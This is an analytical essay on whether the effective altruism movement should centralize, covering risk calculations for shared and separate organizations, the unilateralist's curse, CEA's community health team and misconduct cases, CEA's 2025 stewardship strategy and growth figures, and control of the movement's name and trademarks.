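Now suppose that the ten incorporate separately and have different funders. Each still has a 5% chance of failing, but the failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The average is half a project failing a year under both arrangements. Separation spreads the failures out, which is valuable if the surviving projects can hire a failed project's staff or take over its work.

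Next, suppose all ten have the same funder and none could survive without it. If the funder has a 3% chance of withdrawing each year, independent of the other risks, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance that all ten stop | Chance that at least one stops | Average number that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entity, no shared funder | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Ten entities, separate funders | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40% | 0.5 |
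| One entity, one funder | 8% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Ten entities, one funder | 3% | 42% | 0.8 |

Separate incorporation still reduces the chance of losing everything from about 8% to 3%. But it would not protect the projects if the funder withdrew, and neither would dividing the ten projects into a hundred. To survive that, the projects would need other donors, or enough savings to keep going while they looked for some.

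In a real case, the 5% figure for the shared entity is the assumption I would trust least, because an umbrella organization becomes riskier as it takes on more projects. Suppose each project has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a lawsuit that ruins the whole entity. Ten projects then create an annual risk of about 5%, and twenty create a risk of nearly 10%. Robinson similarly argued that more people had a reason to sue Effective Ventures because it held a lot of money and did many different things.

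### Small groups have risks of their own

The example also assumes that a project is no more likely to fail alone than inside a large organization, and some members of the movement doubt that. In a Forum discussion about whether effective altruism needed more centralization, the original poster argued that too much of its work fell to projects of one or two people. These people often had no manager, colleagues to consult or health insurance, and could spend much of their first year on administration and fundraising. An experienced professional with a family might reasonably turn down such a job.

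The head of the research group Rethink Priorities agreed, though he noted his obvious interest in the matter. He thought FTX had been wrong to prefer new and unproven grantees, because this pushed legal and financial risk onto people badly placed to handle it. A large organization can pay a lawyer to deal with such problems, but someone with a personal grant has to keep it apart from their own money and get the taxes right. After November 2022, some of them also had to wonder whether a bankruptcy estate would try to reclaim it.

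Separation has a drawback if small projects are more fragile. Ignoring the shared funder, if the yearly risk of failure for each of the ten independent projects in the example rose from 5% to 8%, the chance that at least one fails in a year would rise from 40% to 57%. The average number of failures per year would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. All ten failing at once would still be extremely unlikely, but the movement would lose more projects over time.

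One commenter replied that the problem with FTX's grantees was less their size than how they were set up. A small charity or company that keeps proper accounts can legally shield its staff from creditors, and it may have too little money to be worth suing. Court papers from the American settlement, discussed in Habryka's thread, give this some support. They state that suing many of the smaller groups that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical for the estate.

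A large organization also has to use its size well, and Effective Ventures did not. Its projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, yet in mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had only just started and covered the projects operating in Britain. The American charity had no full-time in-house lawyer. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* says that preparing for a crisis would have been much cheaper than hiring outside lawyers at short notice.

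The head of Rethink Priorities conceded that putting projects together concentrates their legal risk, which he considered the biggest drawback of centralization. Another commenter compared this arrangement to a church with a dozen congregations in one corporation, where one rogue minister could make the other eleven congregations lose their assets. Larger organizations can also become timid. A former Rethink Priorities researcher recalled that as the organization grew, he felt less free to publish unpolished or controversial ideas, because a mistake could hurt its reputation and its other work.

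The person who started the discussion later explained that he would like about twenty organizations of fifty people each, rather than a few that size and other people working alone. He thought one giant organization would probably be the worst option. Twenty separate organizations seem a sensible answer to the legal problem, since each could afford competent administration and the failure of one need not bankrupt the others. Projects too small to manage alone could still use a fiscal sponsor, preferably one with a clear policy on risk and a board that has time to oversee them. But if all twenty organizations relied on Coefficient Giving, they would still be at risk if it withdrew its support.

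## What a central organization can do that separate groups cannot

Even twenty well-run organizations with separate funders would share a reputation and a pool of recruits, and occasionally someone who mistreated people at one would move to another. Most arguments for a central organization start from these shared concerns.

### Services that no single group will pay for

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose repairing effective altruism's reputation would cost $500,000 and be worth $50,000 to each of twenty organizations, because they could hire and raise money more easily. The work would be worth $1 million in total, but an organization that paid for it alone would lose $450,000. Each organization does better to wait for another to pay, so the work may never happen.

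CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) suggests that this problem is shrinking for the movement's brand. CEA also takes on programs it believes would not otherwise exist, such as the EA Opportunities Board.

In an ordinary market, a shortage raises prices and draws in new suppliers. *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* points out that the nonprofit world has no such signal. Donors pay for the support that student groups receive, so a shortage of support doesn't show up as a higher price, and someone has to check for it.

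Some services also work best when there is only one. If five forums divided the movement's readers, each would be a worse place to publish. Other work, such as setting up accounts or learning employment law, costs nearly as much for five staff as for fifty, so a large organization can save money by doing it once. Effective Ventures could have made these savings but largely failed to.

The public-goods argument is a better reason for someone to fund shared services than for one organization to run them all. Governments fund public goods with taxes. CEA can't tax anyone, so grants from Coefficient Giving have taken the place of taxes, and Coefficient Giving could just as easily fund several organizations. A central organization can also cut back a service that everyone relies on. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the departing head of CEA's online team estimated that the equivalent of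 slightly more than 1.5 full-time staff were working on the Forum that year, after CEA had reduced its work there. That may be enough to keep the site going, but users who want more have no obvious alternative.

### The unilateralist's curse

Separate groups can also do too much, because it takes only one of them to act. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting and a touch of home. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but his rabbits still destroyed large areas of farmland.

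*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain a general problem that can arise even among unbiased people who want what is best for everyone. Several of them could each carry out a project alone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would help. If the project would do harm, most of them will probably realize this, but it goes ahead if even one of them doesn't. The most optimistic person in effect decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated the project.

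Suppose each of n people wrongly favors a harmful project with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them launches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is about 23% with five people and 64% with twenty.

The paper derives p from how bad the project is. Each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, about one person in six mistakes the project for a good one, so in a group of four there is a 50% chance that someone goes ahead. If the true value is −3, so few people misjudge it that the chance is only about 3% even in a group of twenty. The curse is therefore strongest for projects that are somewhat harmful, or whose harm is hard to see.

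### Which remedies need a center

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the bias. The most obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if the people involved do not know about one another, or if sharing the information is itself dangerous, as it might be with research on a deadly virus. People may also disagree even after sharing everything.

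Someone can correct for the curse without talking to anybody. They ask what the project is probably worth if they are the only one who favors it, and go ahead only if it still looks good. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. In the paper's example, a person who is the only one able to act should do so on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 when two people could act and to 1 when four could. This correction requires some idea of how many others could act, and few people could do the calculation for a real project.

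People can also keep their own opinions but defer to others when deciding whether to act. They might follow an existing law or institution, or hold a majority vote among those able to act and abide by the result. If they can't hold a vote, they can imagine one and go ahead only if they expect the project to win. In the model, with five people and a project worth −1, the chance of a mistake is 58% if anyone can act alone and 3% if a majority must agree.

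Deferring to an institution is the only one of these remedies that requires an institution to exist already. A vote needs an organizer and a decision about who takes part, but a group can arrange both when the need arises. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

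Under the do-ocracy's rule, people should not go ahead with a project that most informed people think is harmful. This is an informal version of the vote, though MacAskill is unsure how often people follow it. A central organization can make the rule work better by knowing who else is considering the same idea and who is competent to judge it, which a newcomer would struggle to find out.

But deferring to others has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor conformity, which *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures,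 and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right balance.

That reply also limits the remedy, because more conformity would only harm a group that is already too timid. MacAskill has noticed that people in effective altruism are sometimes afraid to act unilaterally even when they have no good reason to be.

### When a gatekeeper is wrong

A center that could stop harmful projects could also stop good ones. If a lone gatekeeper wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, those projects never happen. If four funders each wrongly reject 30% of good projects, but make their mistakes independently, and a project needs money from only one of them, the chance that all four reject a good project is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

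This advantage depends on a project needing only one approval. If all four had to agree, at least one would wrongly reject a good project 76% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and one of their examples is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

Having four funders also lets more harmful projects through. If each wrongly approves 5% of them, about 19% will get money from somebody, compared with 5% under the lone gatekeeper. So out of every 100 good projects, the four funders support about 29 that the gatekeeper would have blocked, and out of every 100 harmful ones, they fund about 14 more. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, having four funders is better unless a typical harmful project does more than about twice as much damage as a typical good one does good. A bad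 podcast probably doesn't do that much damage, but a paper explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous could do far more. This is a reason to coordinate closely on a short list of dangerous decisions and very little on anything else.

All these figures assume that people's errors are independent. In effective altruism they often aren't, because people read the same Forum, trust the same experts and depend on the same donor. The table shows what happens if everyone follows a shared opinion on some or all projects, so that they are right or wrong together.

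| | Everyone judges independently | Shared opinion on half of projects | Shared opinion on all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 people launches a harmful project | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| All four funders reject a good project | 0.8% | 15% | 30% |

Shared opinions protect a movement from its lone enthusiasts but remove most of the benefit of having several funders.

The movement's trust in Sam Bankman-Fried looks like a shared error. Many organizations accepted FTX's money, not just one enthusiast acting against the wishes of the rest, and they would probably have approved it if they had voted in early 2022. MacAskill lists whether to associate with a very public new donor among the decisions that affect everyone, which makes it a natural job for a center. But a center would have helped here only if it had discovered something the others did not know, and that would have required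 investigators more than coordination.

### The community health team

MacAskill thinks one of the two strongest arguments for a central organization is that it can deal with people who harm others. Someone who behaves badly in one city can move to another where nobody has heard of them. A team that hears from several groups can see a pattern even if each group knows of only one ambiguous incident. CEA's community health team dealt with 19 cases of interpersonal harm in twelve months around 2021, too few for any one group to have built up much experience.

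According to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its community health team talks to people who have caused harm about how to change, bars some of them from CEA's events and warns other groups and organizations about them. The team also advises on projects that could go badly wrong, such as policy work and programs for minors. This advice is probably the closest thing the movement has to an institutional remedy for the unilateralist's curse. CEA's *Community Health and Special Projects* (2023) describes a tool the team built to spot conflicts of interest by mapping how the boards, staff and advisers of the movement's organizations overlap, a job few separate groups would take on.

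The team has little formal power outside CEA. It can't dismiss another organization's employee, and local organizers can ignore its advice. It gives input on who may attend EA Global but does not decide. It often can't use what it knows, because the person who reported a problem does not want the accused to find out. If it then keeps the accused out of a conference, they have no chance to answer the allegation, but if it does nothing, others may get hurt.

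A trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity resigned in February 2023 over sexual misconduct, and a member of the Community Health team had received complaints about him. *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* (2024) reports what the boards concluded after a review led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The caseworker was a friend of the trustee. The boards found no clear evidence that this biased the response, but the team had no formal way to hand such a case to a colleague. It also had no clear policy on when to alert the boards, and the caseworker did not inform the full boards until after TIME magazine had described the trustee without naming him. The caseworker's manager knew only some of the facts, and the team had not done enough to get more information from at least one of the women involved.

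The boards thought the mistakes were unintentional and did not discipline anyone, but they told the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case. These changes were sensible, though conflicts of interest will be harder to remove because a team that knows the whole movement will often know the accused.

The boards banned the former trustee from Effective Ventures' activities for two years, including jobs, events and shared offices. This one decision covered every Effective Ventures project. A dozen independent organizations would have found it harder to coordinate such a ban. But he could still post on the Forum, and the ban applied to a project only while it remained in Effective Ventures. After the spin-outs, each project would make its own rules without access to all the facts, which is partly why the boards published their findings.

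People have also questioned whether the team should be part of CEA. An older version of its guidance, *What does “community health” mean?*, directed complaints about the team to its own manager, to CEA's chief executive or to Effective Ventures. *Two things that I think could make the community better* argued that the team would be more trustworthy as an independent organization. The team was considering this in 2023 but worried that some coordination would become harder, and it has remained in CEA.

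Lorenz (2026) describes in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* how a colleague at CEA circulated a document containing intimate material about her. Several senior leaders received it, and for about nine months none of them acted to protect her. Lorenz contacted the community health team. To her understanding, the team tried to step in and CEA said it should not get involved in a personnel matter. An outside legal review found that the document amounted to harassment. A second review found sexual harassment under British equality law and concluded that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. CEA's chief executive later sent her an apology that she considered genuine, and CEA hired an experienced personnel manager.

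Only Lorenz has given this account of what happened to the team, but it is consistent with CEA's stated rule that the team is not its HR department. Most employers would have a similar rule. Here it meant the movement's main specialists in handling misconduct had no say over misconduct in their own organization. If the team were independent, no CEA manager could order it to stand aside, but CEA could still refuse to show it the document.

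*Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026) asks people to report incidents confidentially. Lorenz and two colleagues now plan to use the reports to persuade Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and other funders to require minimum standards of the organizations they support. This plan does not depend on CEA, and it could well work better than advice from CEA, since a funder can stop funding an organization that ignores the standards.

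### Noticing gaps, and assuming that someone else has

The community health team also looks for important work that nobody is doing. For a time this included communications, which its staff took on without being experts because they thought no one else would. CEA later hired a head of communications to take over. MacAskill would like to see a whole organization that looks for ways the movement could fail and tries to prevent them.

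However, having someone responsible for gaps makes it easier for everyone else to assume that a task is covered. The team responds with the slogan "loop us in, but don't assume it's totally covered or uncovered." CEA has also published a list, *Things CEA is not doing*, where it says it has had no full-time research staff since about 2017. These warnings take little effort and probably help the people who read them. But CEA has to define the limits of its responsibility more carefully as it takes on more of it as a steward.

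### Local knowledge, competition and lock-in

MacAskill also objects that student activists, academics, national security staff and major philanthropists want different things from effective altruism, and that people in each country know best how to explain it there. These are strong reasons not to let a central office write everyone's plans, but weaker objections to a conference or a complaints team that local groups can choose to use.

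Competition suits courses, newsletters and careers advice because users can choose the better service, which gives every provider a reason to improve. It works less well for handling complaints, because two rival community health teams might each hold half of the reports about the same person, and neither would see the pattern.

The danger of lock-in is harder to contain. If a few early thinkers set the movement's default opinions, people who disagree tend to drift away, and those who remain agree with one another even more. MacAskill heard, similarly, that climate economists relied for so long on a type of model he considers inadequate because William Nordhaus, the first serious economist to work on the subject, had pioneered it. A central organization makes lock-in worse when it chooses the speakers, writes the courses and decides which groups get money. Separate organizations can also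 lock in opinions if their staff have all read the same founders. Their errors are then no longer independent, which weakens the case for having many organizations.

MacAskill gives the most weight to the objection that a center cannot enforce much. CEA's bans and refusals would be harsh penalties for someone who merely disagrees with a strategy, and they may not stop someone determined to do harm. He thinks a formal membership system would be extremely hard to introduce. So a center cannot solve the unilateralist's curse by giving orders, and has to rely on people's willingness to share their plans and listen to advice. It cannot govern the movement, but it can still provide most of the services described above, because they don't require that power.

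Power would still be concentrated without a central organization. Wealth and fame are very unequally distributed, so MacAskill expects a few funders and a few well-known people to dominate however the movement organizes itself.

### Is it easier to decentralize later?

The other argument for a center that MacAskill finds strongest is that a movement can decentralize more easily than it can centralize. If so, staying centralized for now keeps both options open.

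The movement's history offers only mixed support for this. CEA took more than two years to leave Effective Ventures, but it merged with EA Funds within three months of announcing the merger. Giving What We Can was once independent, then merged with CEA and later separated from it. MacAskill writes that effective altruism became more centralized after about 2015, which he thinks was good at the time. These examples are an imperfect test of his claim, since merging two willing organizations is much easier than winning authority over unwilling ones. But they show that breaking up can be slow and that the movement has centralized before.

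The argument also fits poorly with his objections. If a center can achieve little because nobody has to obey it, the option of using one later is worth little. And if centralization drives away people who disagree with the founders, dissolving the center may not bring them back.

Preserving options makes more sense for particular assets than for centralization as a whole. Another organization could probably build a good newsletter or conference in a few years, but it would have much more trouble replacing the community health team's records, which people provided in confidence and might not provide again, or people's habit of reporting problems to one place. Even if the movement split up CEA, it would have good reason to keep those records together, though not necessarily at CEA.

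## What CEA promised as steward and what it has delivered

In 2023 CEA did not want control over the community, but in March 2025 it said that it should "play a leading role in steering, supporting and coordinating the community". The change came under a new chief executive, Zachary Robinson, who started in February 2024. CEA's board had been open to other directions during its search for a chief executive. Robinson decided not to wind CEA down, break it up, rename it or turn it into an AI organization.

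CEA's *Stewardship* (2025) sets out its plan for 2025 and 2026. Before Robinson arrived, CEA had concentrated on infrastructure and support. Now its teams were to aim for the good of effective altruism as a whole, not only the success of their own programs. CEA chose four priorities: growing the movement, improving its reputation, finding more funders for it and strengthening CEA itself. It kept the conferences and the Forum, so a regular user might not have noticed much difference at first.

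### Serving the world or serving the community

CEA accepts several limits on its new role. It disclaims ownership of the movement, wants others to lead alongside it, and plans to spend some of its resources helping them. It also welcomes rival forums and conferences if they are well run. But it won't assume others will do what is needed, and it wants its staff to feel "heroic responsibility" for making sure that somebody does.

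CEA adds that "we exist to serve the world, not the EA community". It is willing to accept friction with members if that would do more good, and to take on work it thinks it can do better than those already doing it.

These positions are usually compatible. CEA expects that helping the community will nearly always be its best way of doing good, and it is normal for a charity to put its mission ahead of its supporters. A malaria charity, for example, doesn't exist to benefit its donors. The positions conflict when CEA and the members disagree about what would help the world, because CEA then decides for itself whether to go ahead.

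A commenter from Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had raised this problem in response to an earlier post, *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA*. The commenter argued that much of CEA's power comes from people seeing it as the community's representative, and that members gave it this power to solve coordination problems between them, on condition that it act on their behalf. If that is right, CEA differs from the malaria charity because it would be using authority borrowed from the people it might overrule.

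The Forum is a good example. In 2025 CEA cut its staff from the equivalent of about five full-time people to about two, while pursuing growth elsewhere. Sarah Cheng, who then ran the Forum, wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that she had wanted to focus on getting a steady supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors, but that this did not quite fit CEA's goals. CEA may well have been right that the staff could do more good on other projects. But its self-imposed limits did not require it to get users' agreement, and its promise to welcome rivals does not help them much, because a second forum would split the readers.

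### The cuts of 2024 and the growth of 2025

CEA's spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff grew only from 24 to 34. In 2024 it cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, and still hired more than 20 people. It could do both because staff had accounted for only 21% of its costs in 2023, and most of the savings came from events, especially EA Global. (Its later accounts imply it spent about $20.4 million in 2024, so the cut may have been closer to a fifth.) It also decided not to try to grow the movement that year so it could build up its own organization first.

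In 2025 CEA did seek growth, and participation in its programs rose 20–25%, against targets of 7.5–10%. Its spending rose 7%, but that included EA Funds and the Oxford office, which joined CEA partway through the year. Without them, CEA spent $20.5 million, only 0.4% more than in 2024.

CEA's core staff grew from 42 to 66 over the year. According to Zach and Oscar, 38 people joined and 14 left, but 13 of those who joined were transfers, nine from Effective Ventures' operations team and four from EA Funds. Without these transfers, CEA would have ended the year with 53 core staff. CEA's operations team grew from 5 to 16 people as the organization prepared to leave Effective Ventures.

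### How CEA counts participants

CEA sorts participants into tiers by how involved they seem to be. The table gives its counts from *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026), which explains them in unusual detail.

| Tier | Examples of what puts someone in it | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Viewing three pages of effectivealtruism.org, clicking a link in the newsletter or logging in to the Forum | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
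| Actively involved | Attending a regional conference or finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after recently using a CEA program | About 2,250 | About 2,700 | 20% |

For the first three tiers, CEA looks only at what a person did that year. Anyone who qualifies for a higher tier also counts in the lower ones, so adding up the rows would count many people more than once. CEA knows the names of people who attend its conferences but not of people who visit its website, so it has to guess how many visitors it has already counted elsewhere.

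This matters most in the lowest tier. The number of visitors who viewed at least three pages rose by about 9,200, which could account for most of the tier's increase of 11,000. But CEA redesigned the website in 2025 and moved its popular board of jobs and other opportunities onto it. Either change could have led the same number of visitors to look at more pages.

The rise in EA Global attendance is more convincing. Attendance grew 28%, from 2,294 to 2,943, while the average cost per attendee fell and satisfaction rose. CEA did not lower its admission standards. It credits the increase mainly to moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails, both of which plausibly bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Attendance at regional conferences grew 13%, from 2,866 to 3,238. Li and colleagues give this increase as 20%, and a few of their other percentages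 don't match their counts either.

The top tier is the closest to what CEA ultimately cares about. It consists of people who used a CEA program in the previous three calendar years and, according to public LinkedIn data, held a high-impact job during the current one. CEA stopped receiving the data in November 2025, so it estimated the full year's growth from the earlier months. About 30% of the increase came from people who already had such jobs and then used a CEA program for the first time. CEA does not claim that its programs caused the career changes behind the rest of the increase.

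CEA also estimates that this tier grew by about 20% in 2024, when it was not seeking growth. The increase in 2025 is therefore poor evidence for the new strategy. CEA thinks the 2025 increase mostly reflects programs from 2023 and 2024, because people take time to find a job.

Costs fell 7% in one of the two middle tiers and rose 3% in the other, so CEA served more people there for about the same money. In the lowest tier, costs rose 24%, roughly in line with participation, or 59% including marketing and communications. CEA says much of the extra money went toward the movement's reputation and was not meant to produce growth.

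### What the steward added

A 25% rise is hard to interpret without earlier figures. CEA describes "moderate decreases" in 2023 and 2024 but gives tier counts only for 2024 and 2025. If participation had fallen by 10% in each of the two earlier years, a 25% rise would have returned it to about its starting level. Vasco Grilo, a reader, asked for figures covering more years for this reason. CEA pointed to older figures for individual programs and said it would keep the request in mind.

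The targets are also a weak standard for judging CEA's performance. CEA based them on its program managers' forecasts of what was ambitious but readily achievable, and says they were not a judgment of how fast the movement should grow. Beating them by more than double could mean that CEA had an excellent year or that the managers' forecasts were cautious.

CEA also chose the measures, collected the data and reported the results. That is normal for a charity, and CEA has been open about many of the weaknesses, but outsiders can check little of what it reports. When Grilo looked at CEA's public dashboard in February 2026, the newsletter figures were a year old. CEA said it had not maintained the dashboard because other projects were more urgent.

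A larger problem is that the figures cover only CEA's programs, not the whole movement. Someone who went to a CEA summit instead of a local group's event would raise the figures without enlarging the movement, while a group without CEA's support could double in size and not raise them. CEA started with its own programs because it has the most influence over them, and it excluded its grants to city and national groups because the data were poor. It thinks including them would have lowered the growth rate somewhat.

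No one can observe what would have happened to effective altruism in 2025 without a steward. Some people may have come back because more time had passed since FTX. The nearest thing to a test is what happened to the programs that CEA cut. The number of people logging in to the Forum rose by 1% after two years of decline, despite the cut in its staff. Many programs shrank only modestly in 2024 despite the large spending cuts. Cheng was surprised by how little her team's technical work had raised engagement with the Forum. These results suggest that participation depends on more than CEA's efforts, though they don't come from controlled experiments and the damage from neglect may take years to appear.

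Even where CEA clearly caused the growth, it may not have done so as a steward. It expanded its summits from three to nine and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, but a CEA that only provided services could have done the same. CEA has less progress to report on the strategy's more distinctive promise, which was to set common goals and coordinate separate organizations. It had begun discussing growth with other community-building organizations by early 2026 and had merged with EA Funds, but its work on the movement's reputation had not yet had a measurable effect on the public.

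Participation figures also don't measure how well a steward behaves. The harassment case that Lorenz described does not affect any of the tiers, but Robinson has acknowledged that CEA made "substantial mistakes" in handling it. Those mistakes could matter more than a few hundred extra conference tickets, because CEA asks people to trust it with reports of misconduct.

### What members thought of the strategy

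Readers mostly welcomed the strategy when it came out. One wrote that the community was important and needed CEA's stewardship. Hardly anyone in the discussion objected to CEA's claim to lead, but several doubted whether growth should come first.

Neel Nanda thought that growth was probably good for the movement but would not have chosen it as the main way to restore morale after FTX. He would have put more effort into governance, trust and explaining what had gone wrong, and he worried that some people would see the focus on growth as a refusal to acknowledge past failures. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that CEA wanted moderate growth over several years and that keeping existing members was part of that growth. She admitted that CEA might drift into overemphasizing growth because it already had the programs to pursue it. Nanda concluded that they probably disagreed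 little about what to do, and he much preferred CEA's other phrase for its goal, "building sustainable momentum".

Chris Leong saw a tension between growth and CEA's principles-first policy of promoting a method for choosing causes. He argued that fewer people will care about the method than about a particular cause, and that a movement can teach its principles more thoroughly if it grows slowly. McCurdy answered that many suitable people have never heard of effective altruism. She cited a study suggesting that fewer than one in five of the New York University students who sympathized with its ideas knew of it. That is a good reply to the worry about numbers, but it doesn't address how well newcomers will learn the principles.

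A user called AnonymousEAForumAccount welcomed the new priority but doubted CEA's record of measuring growth. In 2023 CEA had estimated that projects serving people in the middle stages of involvement had grown by 68% in a year, which looked far too high once later data came in. Angelina Li of CEA replied that the estimate had wide margins of error and that CEA no longer used the method. The commenter also asked why CEA had not clearly announced its decision to stop seeking growth in 2024. Li agreed that a public dashboard for the whole movement would be valuable but was not convinced it would be worth the work. The following February, CEA published detailed figures that met some of these requests, though only for its own programs.

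In May 2026, a former employee made a more fundamental criticism in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026). hbesceli agreed that the movement needs a steward but thought that CEA, as a steward guided by principles, should instead ask whether people in effective altruism really practice them. hbesceli thought this was becoming less true, and that experienced members were drifting away because CEA's programs exist to move newcomers toward particular careers.

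The best evidence for this comes from hbesceli's own work running CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. hbesceli judged the groups largely by whether their members got promising jobs, which gave organizers a reason to push people toward careers CEA would recognize, even while giving supposedly open-minded advice. The same pressure could return, since CEA now cares most about growth in the later tiers and measures the top one by jobs. The broader claim that effective altruism is "dying" rests mainly on personal impressions, and other longtime members reported the opposite. In the movement's 2024 survey, overall satisfaction was stable but older members were less satisfied. As a commenter noted, the survey was too early to capture the new strategy's effects.

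McCurdy replied that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone, and that CEA needs some way to tell whether people are acting. She asked for evidence that CEA was harming the community's health. The philosopher Richard Chappell added that if effective altruism is working well, failing to grow is also a serious loss.

### Plans for 2026 and 2027

CEA set a growth goal of 10–15% for 2026, less than it achieved in 2025, because it wanted to spend much of the year preparing for faster growth from 2027. The goal is 10% for each of the four tiers in the table and 15% for a new tier of people who have only heard of effective altruism. CEA also hired a director of strategy, Rory Fenton, who made measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations a top priority.

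CEA published its 2025 results in February 2026, so a full count for 2026 would normally come in early 2027. In November 2026 Robinson told AFP, in the report published by eNCA, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at October's EA Global in New York. He also said that criticism of the movement since the summer had made people curious about it. If so, some of this year's growth may be due more to that criticism than to CEA's work.

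CEA's strategy for 2027 may address some of the critics' concerns. Cheng shared part of hbesceli's worry. She thought it made sense to concentrate on putting effective altruism into practice only if the work of figuring out how to do the most good was healthy, and she was not convinced that it was. Based on her last conversations at CEA, she expected the next strategy to start covering that work too. CEA would help make sure that somebody continued the research, rather than doing it itself. That role is much closer to stewardship than running a larger conference is.

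## Who controls the name "effective altruism"

CEA has much less control over the name "effective altruism" than over the Forum and conferences it runs, although its own name can give the opposite impression. In 2023, after hearing a couple of members say that CEA held a trademark on the phrase, a Forum user called River searched the American trademark database and found "Centre for Effective Altruism" and "Effective Altruism Global", but not "effective altruism".

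CEA replied that neither it nor Effective Ventures owned the phrase or tried to control how other people used it. They did own the two longer names and the movement's logo, a heart inside a lightbulb. CEA considered itself "among the stewards of the EA brand, but not its owner", because many other groups also shape what people think of effective altruism. It later added that in rare cases it had tried to stop people from identifying with the movement while acting against its principles, though it generally did not do this to members acting in good faith. CEA now claims a leading role among the stewards, but this gives it no new legal rights over the phrase.

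### What the trademarks can stop

A trademark identifies who is behind a product or service. Its owner can usually stop others from offering something similar under the same name or one close enough to mislead people. If a stranger sold tickets to "Effective Altruism Global Lisbon", CEA would have a strong case, because buyers would assume CEA was running it.

But a trademark doesn't stop people from talking about what it names. A journalist can criticize Effective Altruism Global, and a student group can say that it promotes effective altruism. CEA's ownership of the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" doesn't extend to the phrase "effective altruism" by itself.

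River also asked whether anyone can own the name of a philosophy. It is probably too late for anyone to own "effective altruism". American trademark law does not protect a term that the public understands as the name of a kind of thing rather than of one supplier's version of it. A federal court canceled the "Pilates" trademark on this ground in 2000 because instructors needed the word to describe what they taught. Many organizations use "effective altruism" in the same way, and CEA's own disclaimer would make an exclusive claim even harder to win.

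It is less clear who owns CEA's trademarks today. A commercial directory's entry, *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION USA, INC*, credits Effective Ventures' American charity with seven registered marks, including both of CEA's names. It identifies only five of them, and the logo is not one of the five. The entry is undated and may well be old, since it also includes the mark of Giving What We Can, which now has its own legal entities. A project that leaves a charity doesn't get its trademarks unless the charity signs them over. CEA, which has used the names all along, expected to sort out its intellectual property as part of leaving Effective Ventures, so its new American charity probably owns them by now or soon will.

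None of this covers the misuse that some members worry about most. One member imagined a company that puts the lightbulb logo on its slot machines and advertises that all its profits go to effective altruist charities. The company could become the first thing people associate with the name, without anyone else in the movement having agreed to it. This member wanted companies to ask CEA before using the name in their marketing. Another replied that nobody should have that authority, just as no single body should decide who may use the word "Christian" or "utilitarian", and that open disapproval from other members was enough. CEA could probably have its logo removed from the slot machines, but it would have to rely on disapproval to discourage the company from using the name.

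### Intentional Insights

Effective altruists had already tried expressing disapproval in 2016, against a small nonprofit called Intentional Insights. Its head, Gleb Tsipursky, wrote articles promoting rational thinking and effective giving, and began posting on the EA Forum in October 2015.

*Concerns with Intentional Insights*, by Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues, documents many problems with the group. Intentional Insights advertised "active collaborations" with effective altruist organizations based on minor contacts. People it paid praised its work on the Forum, on LessWrong and on its own blog without mentioning the payments, and the group thanked them as if they were strangers. It also exaggerated its results. In one document, it implied that each of Tsipursky's articles for the charity The Life You Can Save led to more than 600 donations. That figure came from a letter by a former employee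 of the charity. The charity itself put the total for all the articles at two or three.

Kaufman and colleagues also withdrew some accusations. They concluded that Intentional Insights had not directly bought fake Facebook likes, though its paid promotion had attracted them. They credited it with getting effective altruism into TIME and the Huffington Post. Tsipursky had apologized for one of the earlier incidents, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and answered the criticisms at length.

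Five people wrote the document as individuals, though one worked for CEA and another for Open Philanthropy. They had no authority over Intentional Insights. Giving What We Can at least had a claim to its own name. Its executive director wrote to Tsipursky in May 2016 asking him to stop claiming its support, but his promotional documents still listed it as a collaborator in mid-October.

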